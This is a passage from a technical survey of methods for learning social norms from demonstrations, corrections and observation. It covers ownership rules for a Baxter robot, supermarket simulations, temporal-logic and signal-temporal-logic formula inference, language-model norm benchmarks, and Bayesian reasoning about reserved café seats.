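The main tests used a simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three people, who each owned five. The true norms forbade throwing away owned blocks, picking up the second person's blocks and collecting red blocks. Tan and colleagues told the system what was allowed for some of the blocks and measured how often its induced rules gave the right answer, averaging over 100 trials.

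| Share of blocks with stated permissions | Correct, owners known | Correct, owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| Half | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| A quarter | 78.7% | 76.1% |

(One passage in the paper gives the middle condition as three quarters, but the results table lists it as half.) A system that assumed everything was allowed would score 58.3 per cent. This is a weak baseline, because guessing the more common answer for each action would score about 75 per cent: throwing away is forbidden for 15 of the 20 blocks, picking up is allowed for 15, and about three quarters of the blocks are not red. With a quarter of the permissions and uncertain owners, the induced rules barely beat that score. The top row measures only how well the rules fit what the system had already been told, because no other blocks were left to test.

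High accuracy also did not guarantee the right rule. Tan and colleagues read the induced rules and found that the rules generally meant the same as the true norms if the owners were known and at least half the permissions had been given. With less information or more noise, the meaning often differed considerably, so a rule that fits these 20 blocks may fail on new ones.

When the system learned during a task, with a correction after each error, it made fewer mistakes than a system that assumed everything was allowed. It averaged 6.32 mistakes against 15 when told to throw away everything it was allowed to, and 6.30 against 8.75 when told to collect the blocks. Inferring owners from bans did not improve its predictions of ownership, which were right about 90 per cent of the time either way. But that test left little to infer, because the system was told who owned a block whenever it was told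 a permission.

On the real robot, Tan and colleagues recorded three demonstrations and reported no success rates. In one, a user stopped the robot from throwing away a red object by saying "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot correctly predicted that the other red objects belonged to the same person and did not throw them away either. In another, it inferred from a few examples that it must not pick up owned objects, and refused to pick up one it had received no instruction about. It also refused a second user's order to throw away the first user's property, but obeyed once the second user claimed to be the sole owner. The system did not check this claim, so a false one would also have worked.

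### Duties inferred from watching

Most people in a shop never correct anyone, so a robot watching them has to guess from their behaviour what they must do. Scheutz and Little's learner makes this guess as cautiously as possible. If it has seen only one action in a given state, it treats that action as obligatory there. If it has seen several, it treats them all as permitted and none as obligatory. It treats any action it has not seen as forbidden, unless someone says otherwise. Further demonstrations can only relax these conclusions, by turning an obligation into a choice or adding another option.

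They tested the method in a simulated supermarket with a grid of 437 squares, where the task was to reach the shopping baskets from anywhere in the shop. Leaving out the goal and the inaccessible squares, 349 remained. From 1,000 demonstrations, the learner derived an obligatory action for 278 of these, or 80 per cent. It then had very little left to learn by trial and error and reached the baskets almost every time from the start of its training, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 rounds. The comparison is uneven, since the demonstrations came from an agent that had already trained for 2,500 rounds. An IRL algorithm took about 50 hours on the same task and recovered a reward much like the demonstrator's, with 1,000 points for reaching the baskets and a loss of 1 per step.

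The 278 learned obligations about which way to step in the supermarket are probably not all real duties. The demonstrator lost a point for every step, so it had learned short routes, and on most squares it took the same route every time. Scheutz and Little concede that a learned obligation may only be the best action, and a learned prohibition only an inferior one. The 80 per cent figure therefore shows how regular the demonstrator was and how much the method narrows the search, rather than how many norms there are.

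The inference can also be too lenient. In the shop with the mat by the doorway, arriving customers step from the mat into the shop, and customers who have paid step from the mat out of the door. A learner that knows only the customers' location permits both actions, so it would allow an agent with unpaid goods to leave. In the full shopping task, Scheutz and Little keep a separate set of permissions for each subtask, such as fetching a basket or paying. The current subtask reflects some of what the agent has already done, which its location alone does not show.

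A second algorithm looks for duties that do not depend on particular squares. It compares several demonstrations, finds the locations they share, and checks which propositions changed between one shared location and the next. Scheutz and Little applied it to two shopping trips, one for chicken and one for lettuce. Both shoppers reached the square by the baskets without a basket and had one afterwards, so the algorithm proposed F O has(agent, basket), which means that eventually the agent is obliged to have a basket. It likewise concluded that shoppers must put something in the basket, pay, and go to the exit.

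These proposals can be checked against the 12 norms that the simulator monitors, which include bans on shoplifting, colliding with people, putting food back on the wrong shelf and stealing carts. None of the 12 requires a basket. The learner mistook part of the shopping task for a duty, and it could not have learned the difference from two shoppers who both wanted groceries. The duty to pay is closer to a real norm, but "eventually obliged to have paid" does not forbid leaving first and paying later. The algorithm proposes only obligations, so it cannot produce the general ban on shoplifting.

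The method also assumes that every action has its intended result. On a slippery floor, an agent may slide into a square where it has never seen anybody. The learner marks that square as forbidden and provides no guidance on how to leave it, even though being there may not violate any norm. Scheutz and Little suggest that more general duties, or a model with common-sense knowledge, could help in such cases. Their claim that the agent never violates norms while learning depends on actions always succeeding.

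Alcaraz's review of methods for discovering norms describes a more basic weakness of learning by observation. If everyone obeys a prohibition, an observer sees no violation or punishment, and has trouble telling a forbidden action from one that nobody happened to want. An agent can discover prohibitions by trial and error, but it has to break them first. A system that asks people is safer but harder to build.

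### Keeping ignorance apart from disagreement

A learner can also record that evidence is missing, rather than treat everything unseen as forbidden. *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, 2017) does this by giving each norm an interval instead of a single probability. The lower end measures how far the evidence supports the norm, and the upper end measures how far the evidence leaves it open. An interval from 0 to 1 means that the learner has no evidence about the norm, while one from 0.49 to 0.51 means that it has plenty of evidence, split evenly. The approach comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, which does not need a starting probability for each norm.

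Each norm is also tied to a context, because people's norms vary by context. When 100 people listed what one is supposed to do in scenes such as a library, a jogging path and a boardroom, 95 per cent of the most common answers appeared for only one scene.

For each new observation, the learner takes a weighted average of the old interval and the new evidence. Suppose each observation has a weight of 0.1 and the learner has no evidence yet about walking in libraries. A clear sign that walking is permitted moves the interval from [0, 1] to [0.1, 1]. A clear sign that it is not permitted then multiplies both ends by 0.9, giving [0.09, 0.9]. Each clear observation narrows the interval, whichever way it points, so the width falls from 1 to 0.9 to 0.81. The width therefore shows how much evidence the learner has, while the interval's position shows whether that evidence favours permission.

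Sarathy and colleagues tested this by feeding judgments from an online survey to two simulated agents, as if the agents were observing people in a library and then in a boardroom. One agent always knew which room it was in. The other was unsure around the threshold between the rooms, and counted what it observed there partly towards both.

| Is it permitted? | Share of people who said yes | Interval, agent sure of the room | Interval, agent unsure at the threshold |
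|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 0.42 | 0.27 to 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.78 |
| Talking in the boardroom | 1.0 | 0.62 to 1.0 | 0.69 to 0.91 |
| Walking in the library | 0.91 | 0.57 to 0.94 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Walking in the boardroom | 0.32 | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.33 to 0.55 |
| Drinking in the library | no data | 0 to 1 | 0.29 to 0.89 |

The agent that knew its location ended with intervals that contain the true share in all four rows with data, and it correctly remained ignorant about drinking in the library. Counting some observations twice gave the other agent narrower intervals that miss the true share in all four rows. It also formed a view about drinking in the library from what it had seen near the boardroom. These are single runs on survey answers, and they cover only permissions, but they show that an agent can have narrow intervals and still attach a norm to the wrong place.

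### Learning which exceptions defeat a rule

Tan and colleagues' system handles an exception to a rule by rewriting that rule. ARIA, the algorithm in Alcaraz's thesis, keeps the rule and learns a separate argument against it. Each argument is a possible fact, such as "alarm = yes". In a given situation, ARIA deletes the arguments whose facts are absent and checks whether the conclusion survives the remaining attacks.

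The search starts with the conclusion alone and tries adding one attack at a time. It scores each version by its number of wrong predictions plus a penalty, which is the number of attacks divided by the square of the number of available arguments. The penalty only affects the choice between versions with the same number of wrong predictions, where it favours the one with fewer attacks.

For example, suppose the shop has 100 records of customers with unpaid goods, and the conclusion is "leaving is forbidden". The alarm rang in ten of the records, and two of those were drills, during which the ban still applied. The conclusion alone is wrong for the eight records with a real alarm. Letting "alarm = yes" attack it corrects those eight but gets the two drills wrong. Letting "drill = yes" attack the alarm argument then corrects the drills. With no errors, two attacks and six arguments (yes and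 no for each fact, the conclusion, and a helper argument that ARIA uses to represent support), the final score is 0 + 2/36, or about 0.06.

To save time, ARIA abandons a line of search when a new attack does not change the predictions. It can therefore miss an exception that changes them only after a second attack is added.

The graph can also explain a decision. In one self-driving car case, the explanation for sparing two people over five was that the two were crossing legally and the number of children was the same either way. Alcaraz compared ARIA with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that doesn't explain its decisions. ARIA had the higher average accuracy over the six data sets, but only because the support vector machine scored 57.8 per cent on heart disease, against ARIA's 79.3. On the other five, the support vector machine was about two percentage points better on average.

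### Language models as proposers of rules

All these learners choose from a list of predicates, propositions or facts that somebody supplied. A language model can instead write down a suspected norm in ordinary words and revise it as evidence comes in. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well current models do this. The model joins a simulated community, such as the customers of a café, and pursues its own goals for 200 steps. The community has a hidden norm, and anyone who breaks it gets a red X that everyone can see for one step. At every step, the model updates a written statement of the suspected norm and its confidence in it. It then has to act on its final statement in new situations, without revising it further.

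The 50 norms are arbitrary so that a model cannot succeed by recalling familiar etiquette. They include closing off an area or a door, prescribing a rhythm of moving and waiting, requiring a queue to bend in a certain way, and restricting who may take which seat. The newcomer succeeds only if it completes its task without violating the norm, and Li and colleagues designed the test so that the shortest route always breaks it. The best model succeeded in 55.3 per cent of cases. Its failures include cases where it stated the norm correctly but did not follow it, as well as cases where it did not discover the norm.

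The models sometimes changed their behaviour after receiving a red X themselves, but they made little use of the ones that other agents received. A newcomer that learns only from its own punishments has to break a norm to get a forbidden example. Watching other agents would give it forbidden examples from the behaviour that is punished, and the allowed examples that a rule learner needs from the behaviour that is not. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) did little to help the models learn from others.

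In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) look at what goes into the written rule. Their newcomer is a small language model that joins two others in debating exam questions. The others share their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages follow a hidden norm, such as including a certain symbol or replacing "because" with a made-up word. Otherwise they reply "No response." A memory of the last ten debates was not enough for the newcomer to learn the norm, even with a much stronger model. It did better with an added component that rewrote its messages to fit the norm. Some versions of this component first wrote a description of the norm, and one of these compared accepted messages with refused ones.

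The researchers then gave the other debaters personal habits that nobody enforced. In one case, the norm required one symbol and the habits involved another symbol and the words "side" and "velmish", but the learned description required all four. Models that followed the norm better generally also copied more of the habits. Paying attention to refusals reduced the copying but did not stop it.

The language models could in principle have separated norm from habit, because a debater who leaves out another's habit and still gets answers shows that the habit isn't required. Tan and colleagues' system would treat this as an allowed example and cut the habit out of the rule, but the language models had no step that forced them to do this. Wynn and colleagues also limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the other debaters habits that would use up many of them, such as opening with a sonnet. Children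 in comparable experiments copy fewer pointless actions when copying has drawbacks. With the strongest model, Gemma 4 31B, accuracy on the questions and compliance with the norm both fell by more than half, which the researchers attribute to the model using its words on the habits.

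## Fitting temporal-logic formulas to demonstrations

A robot can check each action separately against a ban on throwing away other people's umbrellas, but "no exit before payment" concerns the order of events. To learn such a norm from recorded shop visits, a learner has to search for a temporal-logic formula that explains them.

A useful formula has to distinguish the demonstrator's behavior from that of an agent choosing its actions at random. "Always true" fails because it holds for every theft as well as every recorded visit, and "always false" fails because no sequence can satisfy it, not even a lawful visit. The formula should also be short, since a long enough one could list the recorded visits. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) treat fit and brevity as separate goals and search for formulas that do well on both.

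### Violation cost

Their measure of fit rests on the violation cost, which grades breaches instead of merely detecting them. Its exact definition is:

Viol_φ(τ) = the minimum of Σ_{t∈N} γ^t over all sets N of time steps such that τ∖N satisfies φ.

Here τ is the sequence of states, and τ∖N is what remains after deleting the steps in N. Suppose γ is 0.9, the norm is (¬exit) W paid, and a customer steps out by mistake before coming back to pay:

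| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | mat | shelf | mat | doorway | mat | till | mat | doorway |
| True proposition | none | none | none | exit | none | paid | none | exit |

Deleting step 3 is enough to make the formula hold, so the violation cost is 0.9³, or about 0.73. If the customer had instead stood in the doorway from step 3 onwards and never paid, making the formula hold would require deleting every later step too, and the violation cost would be 0.9³ / (1 − 0.9), or about 7.3.

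This measure counts how long a breach lasts, not how much harm it does. If the model included the street outside, a thief who crossed the doorway in one step and walked off would also receive a penalty of only 0.73. Because of the discount, the penalty for the same theft at step 30 would be about 0.04. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge in their 2018 paper that how bad it is to break a real moral norm probably doesn't depend mainly on duration, and suggest that their approach could use other measures.

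Checking every possible set of steps would be hopeless, so the method adds a choice to the product MDP. At each step, the agent sees where it has landed and then either keeps the step, so that the automaton updates as usual, or skips it. Skipping costs 1 and leaves the automaton where it was. For a fixed policy π, the expected violation cost from location s and automaton state q then satisfies

Viol(s, q) = Σ_a π(a | s, q) Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · min{1 + γ Viol(s′, q), γ Viol(s′, δ(q, L(s′)))}.

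Inside the braces, the left-hand term is the cost of skipping the new state and the right-hand term is the cost of keeping it. An agent could otherwise avoid all costs by keeping every state, so the method assigns the maximum cost, 1/(1 − γ), to every pair from which the automaton can no longer accept the run. In the shop, (doorway, violated) is such a pair. A customer who reaches the doorway without paying can skip the step at a cost of 1, or keep it and incur the maximum cost, which is 10 here.

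### What happened and what the demonstrator tried to do

Kasenberg and Scheutz score the fit of a formula in two ways. The state-based score uses only the states the demonstrator visited. To calculate it, they find the way of keeping or skipping the recorded steps that gives the lowest penalty, and they assume the demonstrator acted at random after the recording ended. This assumption is probably false, but assuming the demonstrator kept obeying the formula would make every formula look better than the evidence justifies. The score is the total penalty for the demonstrations minus the total for the same number of random runs, so a lower score means a better fit.

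The action-based score is meant to capture what the demonstrator was trying to bring about. It uses the same lowest-cost interpretation to infer the demonstrator's automaton state at each step, then records which actions the demonstrator took in each pair of state and automaton state. From this record it constructs a policy that chooses at random among the recorded actions, or among all actions if none were recorded for that pair. The score is the expected violation cost of that policy minus that of random behaviour. A demonstrator who keeps trying and failing can still do well on this score.

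A formula's complexity is its number of symbols, so G good has complexity 2 and (¬exit) U paid has complexity 4. Kasenberg and Scheutz searched for formulas with genetic programming, which repeatedly recombines and alters a population of candidates and keeps the better ones. They ran every search 20 times, each with a population of 100 for 50 generations. A run returns the Pareto-efficient formulas, meaning those that no other formula in the run beats on both fit and brevity. The designer has to choose among them, whereas a learner that gives each formula a probability combines fit and brevity in a single number.

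They also restricted the search to formulas of the form G φ, which excludes the shop's norm. Any sequence that satisfies G φ still satisfies it after its opening steps are removed. But removing the opening steps of a lawful visit can remove the payment and leave an exit without one, which violates the norm. Such a formula could express the norm only if someone supplied a proposition, such as *has paid*, that stays true after the payment. The formula would then be G (exit → has paid).

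### SlimChance and CleaningWorld

The first test environment, SlimChance, has a good state and a bad state. The action "try" leads to the good state with probability 0.01 and otherwise to the bad one, while "notry" always leads to the bad one. The demonstrator's norm was G good. In three recordings of ten steps each, it chose "try" at every step and reached the good state once.

With the state-based score, 18 of the 20 runs returned only "always false", and the other two returned G good. The demonstrator was almost always in the bad state, so the states it visited gave little sign of its goal. Kasenberg and Scheutz report nearly identical scores for the two formulas. The reported score for "always false" is −0.31, which is odd because the demonstrator and a random agent should violate that formula equally, giving a score of zero.

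With the action-based score, all 20 runs returned G good. Trying every time yields the good state twice as often as choosing at random, and this score reflects that difference. Five runs also returned the weaker formula G (good ∨ X good), "the state is good now or at the next step". It fitted about twice as well, at −0.94 against −0.46 for G good, probably because a single success satisfies it at two steps. G good stayed on the list alongside it because G good is shorter.

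In CleaningWorld, a robot vacuums a dirty room and has to recharge its battery. The environment has 77 states, and the demonstrator's norm was G ((X vacuum) U roomClean), roughly "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". The environment is deterministic, so the three recordings were identical. In each, the robot vacuumed four times and docked twice, and one unit of dirt remained when the recording ended.

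All 20 runs with each score returned G roomClean and G F roomClean, and none returned the norm that had generated this behaviour. The search included the generating formula, but G F roomClean beat it on both goals: it fit slightly better and used three symbols instead of five. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that the simpler formulas, G roomClean in particular, may describe the behaviour better, since they lead to the same conduct.

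A norm that requires vacuuming and a norm that requires cleanliness lead to the same conduct in this room, where vacuuming is the only way to remove dirt. In a room with a mop, they would permit different things. The recordings could not have distinguished them, so the brevity goal determined which one the robot would carry over to the new room.

The search was also slow. In SlimChance, a run took about three minutes with the state-based score and six with the action-based one. In CleaningWorld, runs averaged more than five and about nine hours, respectively. Kasenberg and Scheutz call the method "certainly intractable" for much larger problems. They also concede that a reward function could express both norms and that IRL would probably find that function faster. Their experiments therefore show that a program can recover a formula from behaviour, but not that a formula is better than a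 reward function.

### Several norms with different weights

The 2017 method explains all of a demonstrator's behaviour with one formula, but people hold several norms, which can conflict. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz give the learner a list of candidate norms φ₁, …, φₙ, and it infers how much each one matters to the demonstrator. Each norm has a non-negative weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The cost of a run τ is the weighted sum of its violation costs, Σ wᵢ Viol_φᵢ(τ).

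The learner searches for weights under which norm-following behaviour would resemble the demonstrations. It turns the demonstrations into a policy that selects at random among the actions the demonstrator took in each situation. It compares this with a Boltzmann policy, a softened version of the best policy that gives each action a probability proportional to exp(−β × expected weighted violation cost). The constant β, set at 150 in the experiment, determines how strongly the policy favours actions with lower violation costs. If two actions have costs of 1.00 and 1.02, the first has a probability of about 95 per cent.

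The softening has a purpose. The exact best policy jumps from one action to another as the weights change, while the softened one changes smoothly, so the learner can improve the weights by small adjustments. Relative entropy measures the mismatch in each state:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ_a P(a) log (P(a) / Q(a)),

where P is the observed policy and Q the softened one. If the demonstrator always took the cheaper action in the example above, the mismatch would be about 0.05. With weights that made the two actions equally costly, it would be about 0.69, so the learner would move away from such weights.

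The test used a three-by-three grid. The agent started in the bottom-left cell, and its two norms were to spend as much time as possible in the top-left cell and to avoid the cell in between. Moves succeeded 80 per cent of the time. The weights on the norms determined whether the agent went straight through the bad cell, passed through the centre, went round by the right-hand edge or gave up on the good cell. Kasenberg and Scheutz also gave the learner two false candidate norms, the opposites of the real ones. The learner received ten episodes of ten steps for each behaviour.

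| Behaviour | True weights (reach good, avoid bad) | Recovered weights | Weights on the false norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the bad cell | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.668, 0.332 | 0, 0 |
| Through the centre | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673 | 0.002, 0 |
| Round the right-hand edge | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898 | 0, 0.019 |
| Avoids the bad cell only | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934 | 0.066, 0 |

In the first three cases, the recovered weights reproduced the demonstrator's policy in every cell, including some the demonstrator had never visited. In the fourth case, the learner recognised the general behaviour but chose the wrong actions in some cells, which Kasenberg and Scheutz attribute to their choice of β.

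The learned weights were less accurate than the behaviour. In the first row, the demonstrator weights the two norms equally, but the learner gave reaching the good cell twice the weight of avoidance. This made no difference in the test, because the agent goes straight ahead whenever the weight on avoidance is less than about 1.82 times the weight on reaching the good cell. In a different grid, where a detour became worthwhile at a ratio of 0.75, the demonstrator would take the detour and the learner would not. More varied demonstrations would narrow the range of possible weights. The running time also grows exponentially with the number of norms, which Kasenberg and Scheutz say makes the algorithm impractical for real systems.

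### Learning when nobody breaks the norm

Comparing the demonstrator with a random agent requires a model of the environment. Without such a model, a learner that sees only lawful behaviour has nothing to compare it with, and the shortest formula that fits is "always true". The survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025) calls learning from positive examples alone "an inherently ill-posed problem".

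In *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) choose the strictest formula instead. The user sets a maximum formula size, and the algorithm looks for a formula within that limit that every example satisfies. No other formula that meets both conditions may be stricter. Without the size limit, the strictest formula would allow only the recorded examples. The algorithm creates its own negative examples as it searches, by finding sequences that satisfy one candidate formula but not another.

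Preferring stricter formulas can be a mistake when learning norms. If every recorded customer paid, both (¬exit) U paid and (¬exit) W paid fit the recordings. The U version is stricter, so if it is within the size limit, the algorithm cannot return the W version, and the agent will count browsing without buying as a violation. No other preference would solve this completely because, as Roy and colleagues note, E. Mark Gold's 1967 work implies that a learner cannot in general identify such formulas exactly from positive examples, however many it is given.

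### Using the demonstrator's economy

In *Learning temporal logic formulas from suboptimal demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021) use a demonstrator's detours to infer which shorter paths break the unknown formula. This replaces demonstrated negative examples, since asking someone to drop a fragile object or crash into an obstacle would be unsafe. They assume that the demonstrator satisfies the formula while keeping some cost, such as the distance travelled, close to the minimum. If the demonstration's cost is at most 1 + δ times the lowest cost of any path that satisfies the formula, then any path with a cost below the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ must break the formula, because its cost is below that minimum.

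Suppose a customer at a shelf is 3 steps from the doorway and 6 from the till, and the till is 5 steps from the doorway. The customer walks to the till and then out, which takes 11 steps. If δ is 0.1, the learner can reject any formula that allows a path of fewer than 10 steps.

| Candidate formula | Shortest path it allows | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| F exit | shelf, doorway | 3 | rejected |
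| F paid ∧ F exit | shelf, doorway, till | 8 | rejected |
| ((¬exit) U paid) ∧ F exit | shelf, till, doorway | 11 | kept |

The program generates a short formula that fits the demonstrations, then searches for a more efficient path that also satisfies it. If it finds one, it adds that path as a negative example and generates another formula. When no formulas of the current size are left, it increases the size limit.

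A norm can only be learned in this way if obeying it takes the demonstrator more effort than ignoring it. If the shelf were 2 steps from the till and 6 from the doorway, paying first would be the shortest route to both anyway, so the visit wouldn't be evidence that the order matters. Chou and colleagues had this problem in a simulation, and a demonstration on a different floor plan established the order.

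The surviving formula in the table also contains F exit, which expresses the customer's wish to leave rather than a norm. The formula therefore mixes the task with the norm, as a reward function learned from shoppers does.

Unlike the methods above, this one can also learn where a proposition is true. The user specifies the number of propositions and the shape of their regions, such as boxes, and the program works out the regions' positions from the path. It uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a standard test for whether small changes could improve a solution. If a path bends where going straight would have been more efficient, the program infers that something forced it to bend and places a region's boundary there.

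Chou and colleagues prove that, when the cost function is known, the basic method returns a shortest formula for which all the demonstrations are optimal, if there is one. The proof assumes that the search space includes the correct formula and regions, that the demonstrations pass the test for small improvements, and that the path planner always finds a lower-cost path if one exists. The faster planner they use for complex robots does not meet the last condition. If the cost function is also unknown, the search may never finish. Even when the guarantee holds, the formula need not be the one the demonstrator had in mind.

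In the experiments, the program recovered the intended formula in three robot tasks:

| Task | Demonstrations | What the program learned | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm prepares a drink | 2 | formula and regions | 3 rounds of 30 minutes |
| Simulated drone inspects a building | 4 | formula, regions and cost weights | 44 minutes |
| Arm delivers soup and crackers in order | 1 | formula only | 5 minutes |

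The drink task shows that the method can tolerate clumsy demonstrators, since Chou and colleagues set δ at 0.7 for people recorded in virtual reality. In the drone task, after a single demonstration, the program confused the building the drone had to avoid with one of the regions it had to visit. A second demonstration corrected this.

The delivery result looks the most impressive, but the researchers had already chosen most of the formula's parts, and the program had to work out how to arrange them. It had 15 propositions to choose from, nine of them about irrelevant objects, and it rejected 13 formulas before it found the right one. A physical arm then carried out the task with different furniture and object positions. The researchers had defined a special operator for this task, meaning "whenever this happens, that must also be true, and this must happen eventually". They also fixed how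 many times each operator was available: four "and"s, four of the special operator, one ordering operator and one "eventually". The correct formula uses all of these except the "eventually".

### Formulas for continuous motion

A norm such as "keep at least half a metre away from people" involves distances and times, which LTL can only describe through predefined propositions. Signal temporal logic (STL) includes the numbers in the formula. Its basic statements are inequalities about measured quantities, and its temporal operators can have time limits. If d is the distance to the nearest person in metres, G_[0,10] (d ≥ 0.5) requires the robot to stay at least half a metre from people for the next ten seconds.

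STL formulas also have a robustness value, which is positive when the motion satisfies the formula and negative when it doesn't. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes it as approximately how far the signal could shift before that result changed. For d ≥ 0.5, the robustness at any moment is d − 0.5. "And" takes the lower of two values and "or" the higher, while "always" takes the lowest value in its interval and "eventually" the highest. If d ≥ 0.5 must always hold over ten seconds and the robot's closest approach is 0.8 metres, the robustness is 0.3. If the closest approach is 0.4 metres, the robustness is −0.1, whether the robot brushed past somebody or stood there for the full ten seconds. Robustness therefore measures the depth of the worst breach and ignores its length, while the violation cost measures length and ignores depth.

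A common way to learn STL formulas is to write a template with blanks, such as G_[0,a] (d ≥ b), and fit a and b to recorded motion. TeLEx, a program by Susmit Jha and colleagues, does this from positive examples by looking for values that make the formula fit the recordings as tightly as possible. Chou and colleagues tested it on a path that detoured through an unknown box. TeLEx returned different boxes in different runs, all of them tight, while their own method found the correct one because it accounted for the demonstrator's aim of keeping the path short. They designed this small example to show that difference.

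Other researchers use STL to help learn a reward. *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) ranks demonstrations by how well they satisfy given formulas and builds a reward that can depend on history. It reports better results than a standard form of IRL in grid worlds and simulated control tasks. Their later *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) reports that the same general approach greatly reduces the number of demonstrations a simulated robot arm needs. In both papers the formulas are given rather than learned, so the results support combining formulas with rewards but do not show that a learned formula beats a learned reward.

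Researchers have recently tried to reduce the human input needed. *Video2STL* (2026) starts from specifications generated by a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, and uses expert recordings of robots walking to fill in the numbers in those specifications. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) learns from recordings that people have labelled as desired or undesired, so somebody still has to supply the negative examples.

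### Doubtful recordings and direct questions

Most of these methods assume the recorded propositions are correct. If the till's sensor failed during one visit, the recording would show a customer leaving without paying, and (¬exit) W paid would no longer fit. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, replace each recording with a group of recordings that differ from it in a limited number of entries. The learned formula must be consistent with at least one member of each group. For the faulty visit, the group would include a version with the missing payment restored. They report that when the recordings were uncertain, their formulas were closer to the true ones than those learned by existing methods.

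A learner can also ask about behaviour that nobody has demonstrated. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a teacher labels sequences of events as acceptable or not and, where possible, answers questions in ordinary language. The method can start with millions of candidate formulas, and each label eliminates all those inconsistent with it. The user can restrict the questions to sequences that could happen in the environment.

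The shopkeeper could then choose between U and W by answering one question about a customer who looks around, buys nothing and is still in the shop at closing time. Asking about someone who leaves without paying would supply a negative example without an actual theft. This works only if the teacher already knows which behaviour is acceptable, though they don't need to be able to write the formula.

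## Bayesian inference over possible norms

If a learner discards every formula that conflicts with a teacher's label, one mistaken label can permanently eliminate the right formula. A Bayesian learner can lower that formula's probability instead. To apply Bayes' rule, it needs a prior, which is the probability of each norm before any evidence, and a likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that norm is in force. The arithmetic is easiest with odds. A norm's odds after an observation are its previous odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the norm is in force divided by its probability if the norm is not.

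### Ten seats, two of them reserved

Suppose the shop has a café with ten equally convenient seats, and a robot assigns a probability of 0.1 to a norm that customers must leave two particular seats free for staff. Customers come one at a time. Without the norm, a customer chooses each seat with probability 1/10. If the norm exists and everyone obeys it, a customer chooses each of the other eight seats with probability 1/8. The choice of one of those eight seats is therefore 1.25 times as probable under the norm as without it.

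After ten such customers, the likelihood ratio is 1.25^10, or about 9.3. The prior odds were 0.1 to 0.9, or 1/9, so the posterior odds are about 1.03. The robot's probability for the norm has therefore risen from 0.1 to about 0.51, even though nobody has mentioned the norm or broken it.

A norm that prohibits more actions gains more support from each compliant observation, because it spreads the same total probability over fewer permitted actions. Joshua Tenenbaum called this the size principle.

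| Seats the norm forbids | Likelihood ratio per compliant customer | After ten compliant customers | Posterior, from a prior of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 2.9 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 9.3 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 2 | 1,024 | 0.99 |

The probability that customers who had never heard of the norm would avoid one particular seat ten times in a row is about 35 per cent, but for five particular seats it is only 1 in 1,024.

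People sometimes violate norms they generally follow. If followers of the two-seat norm comply 95 per cent of the time, each allowed seat has a probability of 0.95/8 and each forbidden seat 0.05/2. A compliant customer now multiplies the odds by 1.1875, and a violation multiplies them by 0.25. With nine compliant customers and one violation, the likelihood ratio is about 1.17 and the posterior about 0.12, barely above the prior. Under a norm that allows no lapses, the same violation makes the posterior zero, and no later evidence can raise it. However, allowing for lapses also weakens the evidence from compliance, so ten compliant customers raise the posterior only to 0.38 at a 95 per cent compliance rate.

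This inference depends heavily on the assumption that the seats are equally convenient. If the two seats were in a draught, customers would avoid them anyway, and finding them empty on ten mornings would be very weak evidence of a norm. Every method below estimates what people would have done without the norm, and many of the errors come from that estimate.

### Comparing a demonstrator with chance

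*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) turns the café calculation into a general score. The paper treats a specification as the set of acceptable runs of some fixed length, and assumes the learner knows the environment's transition probabilities. The score for each specification depends on p, how often the demonstrator satisfies it, and q, how often an agent choosing actions at random would satisfy it.

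Knowing p does not determine how the demonstrator behaves, since many patterns of behaviour have the same success rate. They choose the pattern with maximum entropy, meaning the one that assumes nothing beyond p and the dynamics. Because a run either satisfies the specification or doesn't, the result is simple. The probability of a run is its probability under random action, multiplied by

- p/q if the run satisfies the specification;
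- (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it does not.

In the café, q is 0.8 and p is 0.95, which gives the same factors of 1.1875 and 0.25.

For n demonstrations, of which a share p satisfy the specification, the logarithm of the score is

n × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The bracket is the relative entropy between the demonstrator's success rate and the random agent's. The uninformative formulas "always true" and "always false" both score zero. A specification and its negation would get the same score, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give zero probability to any specification that the demonstrator satisfies less often than the random agent does.

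A learner can estimate p and q without building a product MDP for each formula, which Kasenberg and Scheutz's genetic search has to do.

The score does not favor simple specifications, since every candidate that passes the test against chance has the same prior probability. When the demonstrator never fails, the logarithm of the score is −n ln q, which grows without limit as q shrinks. A specification that accepts only the recorded runs would therefore score higher than every sensible norm, unless the designer excludes it from the candidates.

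Luck is another difficulty, as it was for Kasenberg and Scheutz's state-based score. In SlimChance, where trying works one time in a hundred, a demonstrator who tries ten times has about a 90 per cent chance of failing every time. A learner that estimated p from those ten failures would get zero, which is below the random agent's rate of 0.005, so it would rule out the norm the demonstrator was following.

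### Bayesian specification inference

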